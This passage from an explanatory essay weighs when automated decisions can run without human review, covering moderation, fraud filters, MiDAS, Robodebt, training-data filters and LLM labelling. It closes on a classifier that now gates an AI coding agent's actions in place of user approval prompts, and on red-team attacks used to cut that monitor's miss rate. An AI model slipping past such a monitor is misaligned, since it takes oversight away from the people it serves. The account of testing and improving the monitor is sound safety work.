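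In the break-even rule, this harm belongs in k, the cost of a check. A review that costs 30 cents in wages may cost several dollars once harm to the reviewer is included. EFF considers sparing moderators the main benefit of automation, and Meta cites repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to machines. This is a good argument for removing human review of graphic material, particularly if the catch rate is low. It doesn't apply to people who read spam or decide whether a joke broke a rule, so it doesn't justify cutting all moderators.

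Automation doesn't end all human exposure to graphic material, because people have to label the examples that train the models. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of the people who did this work, and often suffered for it, now look likely to lose their jobs to those models. Auditors also have to see some of the material, but far less. If a platform handles 100,000 graphic items a day and audits 3,000 a month, people see one item for every thousand they would otherwise have reviewed. With so few items, the company can afford good pay, short shifts and proper psychological care.

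Graphic videos can be evidence of war crimes, which makes them risky to delete automatically. A filter may treat a witness's footage of a killing much like footage that the perpetrator published to celebrate it. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could know how much evidence of serious crimes was disappearing this way. A platform can avoid this loss without making moderators watch such videos by automatically hiding each one and keeping a copy that investigators or the person who filmed it can request later.

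## Fraud detection without human reviewers

The gardener from the forum orders a new saw for €80, late at night, from a shop they have never used and on a phone they bought that week. Before paying the shop, the gardener's bank runs the payment through a fraud filter. The filter uses the amount, the hour, the device, whether the customer has paid this shop before and their spending in recent months. The Council of the EU's (2026) agreed text for a new Payment Services Regulation also requires such filters to take into account lists of stolen login details, known fraud patterns and signs of malware. A model combines this information into a score, and the bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the gardener to confirm it in an app.

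A shop's checkout page waits a few seconds for the bank to approve or decline a payment, so nobody at the bank could review it first. The volume of payments alone would also rule out reviewing each one. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, handled 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025. The paper's simulation of Pix assumes that an analyst typically needs six minutes to review a suspicious transfer. At that pace, checking every transfer would take about 3.7 million analysts working 160 hours a month.

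### Why asking the customer works

If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may notice it on a statement and dispute it. The card company can then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. If the bank declines an honest payment, such as a gardener's order for a saw, the shop loses a sale and the gardener doesn't get the saw. The bank can correct this mistake within a minute by asking the gardener to confirm the payment, because the gardener knows better than any analyst whether they ordered a saw.

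Suppose that approving a fraudulent €100 payment costs a bank €100 and declining an honest one costs it €10. If the bank can only approve or decline, it should decline when the chance of fraud exceeds about 9%. Now suppose it can also ask the customer to confirm the payment, which stops 90% of frauds and costs an average of 50 cents per honest payment because a few customers abandon the purchase. The bank should then approve when the chance of fraud is below about 0.55%, ask when it is between 0.55% and 49%, and decline only above that. For most of the payments it would have declined, the bank now asks the customer, who knows whether the payment is genuine.

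Confirmation fails if a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, this kind of manipulation accounted for about 9% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, but 74% for credit transfers. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% on cards.

Instant transfers are also harder to reverse than card payments. Brazil's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims in 2025, because thieves move the money on within minutes. A bank's reasons for screening card payments without staff therefore may not apply to instant transfers. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains two ways the new EU rules would help. Banks would generally have to refund customers tricked by someone posing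 as their bank, and customers who raised a spending limit by phone or app would by default wait four hours for the change to take effect.

### Honest payments that the bank declines

Fraud is so rare that most of the payments a good filter declines can be legitimate. Card fraud totaled €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of card payments and roughly 0.015% of their number, according to the EBA and ECB. At that rate, about 150 in a million payments would be fraudulent. A filter that caught 120 of those and wrongly declined one legitimate payment in 1,000 would block about 1,000 legitimate payments, or 89% of all the payments it declined.

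Few customers whose honest payments are declined will report the mistake. A gardener trying to buy a saw may use another card, shop elsewhere or blame the shop's website. The bank's records then show a declined payment and no fraud, just as they would after a correct decline. Zeimarani and colleagues can count false declines in their simulation because they decide which transfers are fraudulent, but a real bank never finds out how a blocked payment would have ended. If the bank trains its next model only on approved payments, the training data will include none of the honest payments that the old model declined.

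Analysts' decisions don't fill the gap either, because analysts see only the cases the model found hardest. In an example from *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), those cases make up perhaps 5% of online purchases.

A bank can estimate how many of its declined payments are honest by letting a small random share of them through. Suppose it declines 100,000 payments a month, lets 1,000 of them go ahead, and waits a few months for disputes. If customers dispute 150, then about 85% of the declines were probably mistakes, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That would be about 85,000 honest payments a month. At €80 each, the 150 frauds would cost the bank €12,000.

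That estimate would be slightly inaccurate, because disputes are an imperfect record of fraud. The bank can limit the cost by sampling large payments less often and weighting the results accordingly. It should also bear the losses itself, because customers didn't volunteer for the experiment. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* similarly permits automation only where random audits support it. It counts only audits old enough for the outcome to be known, and leaves the remaining cases with analysts.

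### A permission that depends on the fraud rate

EU law normally requires customers who pay online to prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, a check called strong customer authentication. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the technical standards, lets a payment company skip the check if its real-time analysis identifies the payment as low-risk and both the amount and the company's fraud rate are below set limits. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits for card payments.

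| Largest payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Expected fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The exemption waives a check by the customer, not a review by staff, who wouldn't have looked at the gardener's payment in either case. But it is a good model for a rule about staff review, because a company earns the exemption through its results and can lose it.

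The company calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote card payments by the value of all its remote card payments over 90 days. It must count a fraud even if it recovers the money. If the rate rises above the limit, the company has to tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until the rate has stayed within the limit for a quarter.

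The EBA has confirmed that the rate covers all remote card payments, including those where the customer proved their identity. The exempted payments can therefore have a higher fraud rate than the limit. Suppose half of a company's payments by value go through authentication and have a fraud rate of 0.03%, while the exempted half has a rate of 0.08%. The overall rate is 0.055%, which is low enough to exempt payments of up to €250. These numbers are realistic, since the EBA and ECB found a fraud rate of about 0.08% for card payments exempted on this ground in the second half of 2024, more than twice the rate for cards overall. The exemption accounted for about 29% of the remote card payments made without authentication that year.

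A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't count false declines. A company just above the limit can get below it by declining more transactions from honest customers, and the formula counts this as an improvement. A similar rule for removing human review would need a limit for each kind of error. It would also need to take effect sooner, since a company can exceed the limit for almost six months before it has to stop.

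The limits still apply, but they may change. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that national governments adopted the new regulation by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, 2026, and Parliament has scheduled its final vote for December 14. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. The agreed text allows an exemption based on risk analysis but leaves the conditions, including how to calculate fraud rates, to new standards that the EBA will draft.

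### Which alerts to give to analysts

Banks that automate most decisions usually keep some analysts for suspicious cases, but too few to review them all. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested a way to divide this work using a public dataset of one million synthetic applications to open a bank account, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the system then divided these alerts equally among nine simulated analysts and an automated classifier.

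The system learned from past decisions which analysts tended to be right about which kinds of application. It then assigned each batch of alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. This reduced that cost by 8.4% on average. However, in the scenarios where wrongly rejecting an applicant mattered least, its predictions about which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

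The main reason for caution is that the analysts were simulated. The researchers wrote formulas for their mistakes and made sure that each analyst cost less than rejecting every alert. In one scenario, out of every 100 alerts, the analysts wrongly rejected 25 honest applicants and missed 2 of about 11 frauds. The experiment is evidence that a bank can make better use of helpful analysts, but it can't establish that real analysts are helpful. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) offers a larger test with 50 simulated analysts and 300 scenarios, created because no public dataset of this kind existed for fraud. To find out whether its own analysts help, a bank would still have to plant known frauds and honest cases among their alerts.

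Alves and colleagues also warn against training a classifier to specialise in the cases it decides itself. Such a classifier would be worst at the cases it passes to analysts, and it would have to handle those cases if the analysts were away. This problem is even bigger for a bank that plans to dismiss its analysts.

Analysts' schedules can matter as much as which alerts they review. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, the transfer goes through if no analyst has reviewed it by then. When the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired unread under one fixed rule for sending alerts. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when alerts arrived cut that to 2%. With half the team, a fixed rule no longer did better than one that sent fewer alerts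 as the queue grew. These results depend on assumptions about analysts' speed and accuracy, including that they stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim makes the payment.

### When the bank freezes the account

A bank could use the same fraud score to decline a gardener's payment for a saw or to freeze the gardener's account. It might call both fraud prevention, but the gardener can pay for the saw with another card, while a frozen account may hold their wages and next week's rent. The harm grows each day the account stays frozen. If the bank suspects money laundering, the law may forbid it from explaining the freeze, so the gardener can't tell which fact to correct. Such a freeze could easily count as a significant decision under data protection law.

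In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Bank of America had replaced proper fraud investigations with an automated filter that used a few simple warning signs. The bank applied the filter when people who received unemployment benefits on prepaid cards reported payments they hadn't made. If the filter flagged a cardholder, the bank rejected the claim and froze the account. Two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million.

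The system did not meet the requirement that people be able to find and undo errors, because the bank treated victims' fraud reports as evidence against them, and a report could lead to a freeze. Its errors also hurt people who had little money to spare during the pandemic, while the bank saved money on investigators.

A bank can stop a suspicious payment automatically and still let wages come in and rent go out. If it thinks it must freeze the whole account, a person should examine the case within hours, and the freeze should end automatically if nobody does, unless a court or the law requires it to continue. Under the new EU rules, a payment company may not close a customer's account solely because another company has shared a suspicion of fraud, unless it has assessed that information itself.

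### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what benefit claimants reported with what their employers reported. Where the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their online accounts. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by the system without a person looking at the case. They then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

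The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 of these cases had found that 93% were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings in which staff were involved, 44% were wrong. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But when people take part in a process and almost half its findings are still wrong, adding reviewers isn't enough to fix it.

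MiDAS failed nearly every criterion for removing human review. The agency could have run it beside its staff and measured the error rate before giving it any power, and a sample of even 100 findings would have revealed the problem. A wrong finding could cost a person thousands of dollars. People had a right to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages, after the normal appeal deadline had passed. The state made those seizures as though someone had proved fraud.

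The Michigan system also labeled claimants as fraudsters if they didn't answer a questionnaire in time. In Brazil, by contrast, a customer's transfer goes ahead if an analyst doesn't get to the alert in time. An operator who removes human review has to decide what happens when nobody responds. For serious accusations, the system should take no action, at least until a person has looked at the evidence.

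The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, nearly nine years after some of them were accused.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The welfare department already compared its records with annual income figures from the tax office. Before the scheme, staff usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work and required recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't provide evidence, the software divided their annual income evenly among the year's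 26 fortnights.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging annual income could show a debt where none existed. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of unemployment. The method was most likely to be wrong for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits.

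The staff whom Robodebt replaced were useful because they gathered information that the software didn't have. A reviewer who saw only the same annual figure would have caught few of these errors, but an officer with the payslips could catch nearly all of them. The department therefore removed the part of human review that caught the most errors. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and recipients had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old.

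The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis, and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. It also heard about harm that no refund can repair, from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

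People could appeal Robodebt decisions to an administrative tribunal outside the department, and from 2017 some members repeatedly ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in court, but it kept using the same method on everyone else until November 2019. An operator who relies on appeals therefore needs someone with the power to stop the pipeline when several appeals succeed for the same reason.

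In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor and audit automated government decisions. Such a body could have checked a few hundred debts against payslips in 2016 for a tiny fraction of what the settlements cost.

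## Selecting and labelling data without human reviewers

AI developers let programs make billions of decisions about which web pages to include in the text that trains a language model, and researchers increasingly let models label their data too. When a program drops a page, the page's author never finds out and so can't dispute the decision, as people could dispute a Robodebt debt. The model just learns from slightly less text. A single wrong decision rarely matters, but a program can repeat the same mistake millions of times, or let through one item that is a crime to possess, and someone may train a model on the result before anyone notices.

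### From a web page to training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Suppose the archive includes the gardening forum's thread about pruning an apple tree. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that would determine whether the thread enters Dolma 3, the training data for a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

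A program first extracts the thread's text from the surrounding menus and code. Simple rules then remove pages that have banned words in their address, are too short or too long, or are full of symbols or repetition. A small classifier estimates whether the text is English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below 0.65. It also drops pages with fewer than five sentences, so it would remove even a perfect four-sentence answer about pruning. These thresholds are judgement calls, and *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a newer dataset, accepts English scores above 0.5.

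The next step is deduplication, because the archive holds many copies of the same pages. One program removes exact copies. Another compares short sequences of words and treats two pages as duplicates if they share at least 80% of the sequences found in either one. A third cuts repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as a site's standard footer.

Finally, one classifier assigns the thread to one of 24 topics and another scores its quality. The team trained the quality classifier with explanations, answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and used the best text up to seven times.

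| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl archive | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rules and the language check | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

People were more involved in filtering a separate collection of academic PDFs, which contained personal data. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Human annotators helped decide which types of document were unsuitable and which personal details mattered. Gemma 3, a Google language model, then classified 156 million documents from their opening pages, and the filter removed about 8 million.

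### Why nobody reads every page

Reading 252.6 billion pages at ten seconds each would take about 365,000 people a year and cost over $10 billion at $15 an hour. Excluding deduplication, the rules and classifiers processed the same pages for about $11,300 of computer time, or less than five cents per million pages.

Most pages aren't worth ten seconds of a reviewer's time. Training the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million and used nearly four billion documents, so a useless document wastes less than a tenth of a cent. Paying a reviewer four cents to find it costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

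Junk data may not harm large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on versions of it cleaned with five standard filters. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) did best on the unfiltered sample if trained for long enough. Many even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together.

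Filtering still saves money. Extrapolating from these small experiments, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of Common Crawl unfiltered would be worthwhile only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training runs they cite. They also expect consistent falsehoods to do harm, because a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough pages contain that claim.

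However, they judged each model by how well it predicted text from three datasets, two of them filtered and the third written by AI. A model that never learned a dialect missing from all three would score no worse. One of the three, C4, is known to be missing dialect text.

### Whose pages the C4 blocklist removed

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a set of English web pages from April 2019. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where blocking too much does little harm. Applied to whole web pages, it could remove a long medical article because of one word.

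*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual text. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The list removed 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 42% of those in African American English. The researchers didn't know who had written each page, so they used a program to estimate the dialect from the wording. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read some of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

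An ordinary audit would probably have missed the difference in removal rates between dialects. Judging from the figures, only about 0.1% of the documents were in African American English before the blocklist was applied, so a random sample of 3,000 would have included about three. The overall removal rate of 8% would have looked unremarkable. Losing any one of those pages did almost no harm, but Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work worse for the people whose writing is missing.

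### Filters that learn what good text looks like

Developers have since added classifiers that score a whole passage instead of matching single words. These can be biased even if nobody wrote a biased rule. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as text length. Dolma 3 ranks pages within each topic, which prevents a low-scoring topic from being removed entirely. But a dialect that rarely occurs in the examples of good text could still score badly in all 24 topics.

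Word lists are also still used. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of these four filters, the list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men. The list flags a much smaller share of all such sentences on the web.

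Two annotators also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an ordinary false positive rate. The annotators disagreed with each other 15% of the time. Still, the result is bad enough that a developer using one of these filters should read some of what it removes.

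The developer should choose that sample by group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters on African American Language from dialogues, hip hop lyrics and social media, as well as on ordinary web text. A developer could test the filter in the same way on every dialect that matters to the model's future users and compare how much of each it keeps.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to images, which the non-profit LAION collected automatically from the web. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

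The Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B using hashing, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint that software can compare with those of known abuse images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers identified more than 1,000 abuse images after checking only part of the dataset. The Observatory's own summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, adds that the images came from a wide range of sources, so blocking a few notorious sites wouldn't have been enough.

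A sampled audit would almost certainly have missed the illegal images. If 1,000 of 5.8 billion images are illegal, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing even one. Software can compare every image with the fingerprints of known illegal ones without anyone having to look. But fingerprint matching finds only material that someone has already identified, so a developer also needs a classifier to detect new illegal images and trained specialists to handle suspected cases.

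LAION took the datasets down and, according to Fortune (2023), said it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. In August 2024 it released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed. The new version helped developers who started afterwards, but not those who already had copies. In a 404 Media article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

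Withdrawing the index also didn't change the models. People had already downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to their own computers. Thiel said it was the most popular model for generating explicit images because users disliked the later versions with more filtering.

### Why errors are hard to fix after training

Before training, a developer can correct a dataset by deleting an item or by changing a rule and rerunning the program. Rerunning all of Dolma 3's rules and classifiers would cost about $11,300, not counting deduplication. After training, what the model learned from an item is spread across billions of parameters, so the developer can't simply delete it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model, which would cost about 240 times as much for the larger Olmo 3 model.

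According to Dodge and colleagues, OpenAI found after training GPT-3 that a bug in its filtering had left some test questions in the training data. Retraining was too expensive, so OpenAI estimated how much the leaked questions had affected the test results.

Developers have cheaper options. They can train a model further to discourage a behaviour, or block some of its outputs, but neither changes the copies that other people have downloaded. Blocking outputs also can't teach a model a dialect that a filter removed from its training data.

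The best time for people to check a sample of the data is just before training, when a mistake in a rule costs thousands of dollars to fix instead of the millions it would cost after training.

### When models label research data

A political scientist who wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones needs labels for thousands of sentences, which a language model can produce in minutes. One wrong label is harmless, but if the model is right 95% of the time and makes most of its mistakes on Conservative sentences, those mistakes can look like a difference between the parties.

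Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of problem changes a conclusion. They repeated 37 social science labelling tasks, including judging political ideology, detecting humour and identifying misinformation. Using 18 models and several wordings of the instructions for each task, they produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, most of them about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

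GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate:

| Mistake | Share of relevant hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Finding a difference where human labels show none | 26% |
| Missing a difference that human labels show | 32% |
| Finding a difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Labels from GPT-4o led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about 50% of the time. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. On one task, even labels with 93% accuracy led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

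Researchers can produce these errors accidentally or deliberately. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference, so a researcher could try many combinations and report only the convenient result. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publicly commit to their models and instructions in advance and report every combination they test.

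Today's models would probably do better, since the newest ones in the experiment date from early 2025. But accuracy alone may not solve the problem. Moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion lowered the risk only from 36.6% to 31.6%. The method also exaggerates some small errors, because a few changed labels can push a borderline result across the usual threshold for significance.

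### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine labels with a few human ones. The machine labels give a first estimate, and a random sample with both kinds of label shows how far to correct it:

corrected share = machine share overall − (machine share in the sample − human share in the sample)

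Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the gardening forum's 100,000 comments are hostile. A model labels 30% of them hostile, and people then label a random sample of 500. In that sample, the model labels 160 comments hostile (32%) and people label 120 (24%). The model's share is about eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 8%, or 22%.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 500 comments. Suppose the model wrongly labelled 45 of them hostile and missed 5 hostile ones. The 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for an estimate from the 500 human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label nearly twice as many comments to get the same precision. Using only the machine labels would give a margin of 0.3 points, but the estimate would be too high because the model labels too many comments hostile.

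The sample must be drawn at random from the same comments that the estimate covers. To compare newcomers with veterans, the researcher would need human labels for both groups, because the model may overestimate hostility in only one. The method also doesn't correct individual labels. It could estimate how many harmless pages a filter removes without identifying which to restore, or correct the forum's hostility rate while a friendly member remains labelled hostile.

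Even after correction, a small sample can miss real differences. Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods, which reduced false findings to the expected level but increased the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. Using just 100 human labels alone kept false findings to about 10%, compared with 30–40% for simply mixing human and machine labels. A researcher announcing a surprising discovery should accept more missed differences to get fewer false findings, while someone searching for ideas to test later might accept more false findings to miss fewer real differences.

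### Human labels contain errors too

Human labels are an imperfect standard of truth because some of them are wrong. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used AI test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2024, Gema and colleagues had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a popular test of knowledge. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

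A model that disagrees with a human label may be right. If the people in the hostility example mistook dry humour for hostility, prediction-powered inference would reproduce their mistake. Baumann and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding items on which annotators disagreed, but researchers can't always do that, because the hard cases may be the ones they want to study.

These audits are a good reason to improve the human sample rather than abandon it. Two people can label each item separately, and a third can settle their disagreements. Software can help choose which labels to recheck. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels, and people confirmed that about half of them were wrong. Rechecking flagged labels is a far better use of a reviewer's time than rechecking labels at random, although estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample.

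### Which steps need people

The amount of checking should depend on how errors accumulate and what people will do with the data.

| Step | Result of repeated mistakes | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exact copies | Almost none, since one copy remains | Test the program, then let it run |
| Filtering by language, words or quality | A model learns little from some groups or about some subjects | People read kept and removed text from each group before training |
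| Removing personal data | A model may repeat someone's private details | People set the rules and read samples of what passes |
| Screening for known abuse images | Copies spread and models learn from them | Software checks every image, and specialists handle new suspected cases |
| Labelling data for a statistical result | A false conclusion | People label a random sample from every group in the comparison |
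| Writing answers for a test set | Every model gets a misleading score | People check every answer |

Test sets are small enough for people to read in full. One wrong answer in a test set affects the score of every model evaluated on it, while the same wrong answer among billions of training documents would hardly matter.

Labels can also become riskier when someone reuses them for another purpose. On 20,000 test documents, Dolma 3's topic classifier agreed with the reference labels 76% of the time, but it missed 42.5% of the pages those labels marked as adult content. For Dolma 3, a wrong topic mainly changes how often the training mix includes a page. If another company used the classifier's labels to keep adult pages out of the training data for a children's chatbot, it would let through more than two-fifths of those pages.

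## How unreviewed automation spreads to higher-stakes decisions

Scope creep occurs when people use unreviewed automation for decisions with higher stakes than the ones it was approved for. Reusing Dolma 3's topic labels to screen pages for a children's chatbot would be an example. Scope creep can happen even if nobody decides that a high-stakes decision needs no reviewer.

### Four ways the stakes can rise

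Suppose auditors read 3,000 of the filter's spam decisions, and the gardening forum then lets it hide spam without a moderator. Staff like the results, so they let the filter hide rude comments too, and later let it suspend members whose comments it has hidden three times. The audit covered only spam, so the forum has no evidence of how well the filter makes either of the new decisions.

The stakes can also rise when the filter's job stays the same. Another forum may import its spam flags and ban every user flagged. The company that hosts the forum may switch the filter on for 1,000 other sites, so that one faulty update hides comments on all of them. The forum may also lose the moderators who could replace the filter. Five of them could once have taken over for a weekend, but after two years three have left and the other two haven't judged a borderline comment in months. If the forum requires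 a new approval only when staff change the filter's job, the requirement will apply to the decisions about rudeness and suspensions but to none of these changes.

When volume grows and reviewers leave, the share of items people can check falls further than it would from either change alone. Suppose a pipeline handles 50,000 items a day and the company has 100 reviewers who can each check 500, so they could take over all of the work. If the volume grows to 200,000 and the company keeps 20 reviewers, its nominal manual backup can cover only 5% of the items.

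### Savings, competition and a run of luck

The savings from removing a reviewer appear in the next budget, but the harm from errors may fall on customers or appear years later. A company whose rivals launch products faster will also be reluctant to restore a slow check.

A run of apparent success can be misleading. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules, but their idea of what was normal had shifted a little with each flight.

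That launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still all be safe about 38% of the time. A company that has run an unreviewed pipeline for a year without a scandal may know just as little about its rare errors.

Function creep is a change in a system's purpose, not its standards. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) as a change in a data system's proper activity that transforms the system imperceptibly and is therefore open to challenge. For example, the EU set up its Eurodac fingerprint database to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and later let police search it. Such a change may be justified, but people can't debate it if they don't notice it.

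Users extend automation too, often because they are tired of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of prompts in March, and the company's figure for August was 97%. Anthropic also reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, so someone who only wants to stop approving a Python test can end up approving any Python program the agent writes.

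### From a preview to most Claude apps

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces those prompts with a classifier, went from an experiment to a default in less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| March | Optional research preview in Claude Code on the Team plan |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans |

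At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. By August, the company advised personal review only for high-stakes production changes. It initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so their administrators could examine the change. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan by late November.

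This expansion can look careful because each stage followed more testing and the human check it replaced was poor, as the experiment with 1,053 testers showed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode also sets aside the broad rules users had written for themselves, so for some people it reduced what the agent could do unchecked.

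The October step has less public evidence behind it. Anthropic reports that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but says the data it published in August are specifically for Claude Code. Some of the classifier's improvements depend on facts about code, such as whether a repository is public or whether a command would discard unsaved work, and there is no such fact to check when an email is addressed to the wrong customer.

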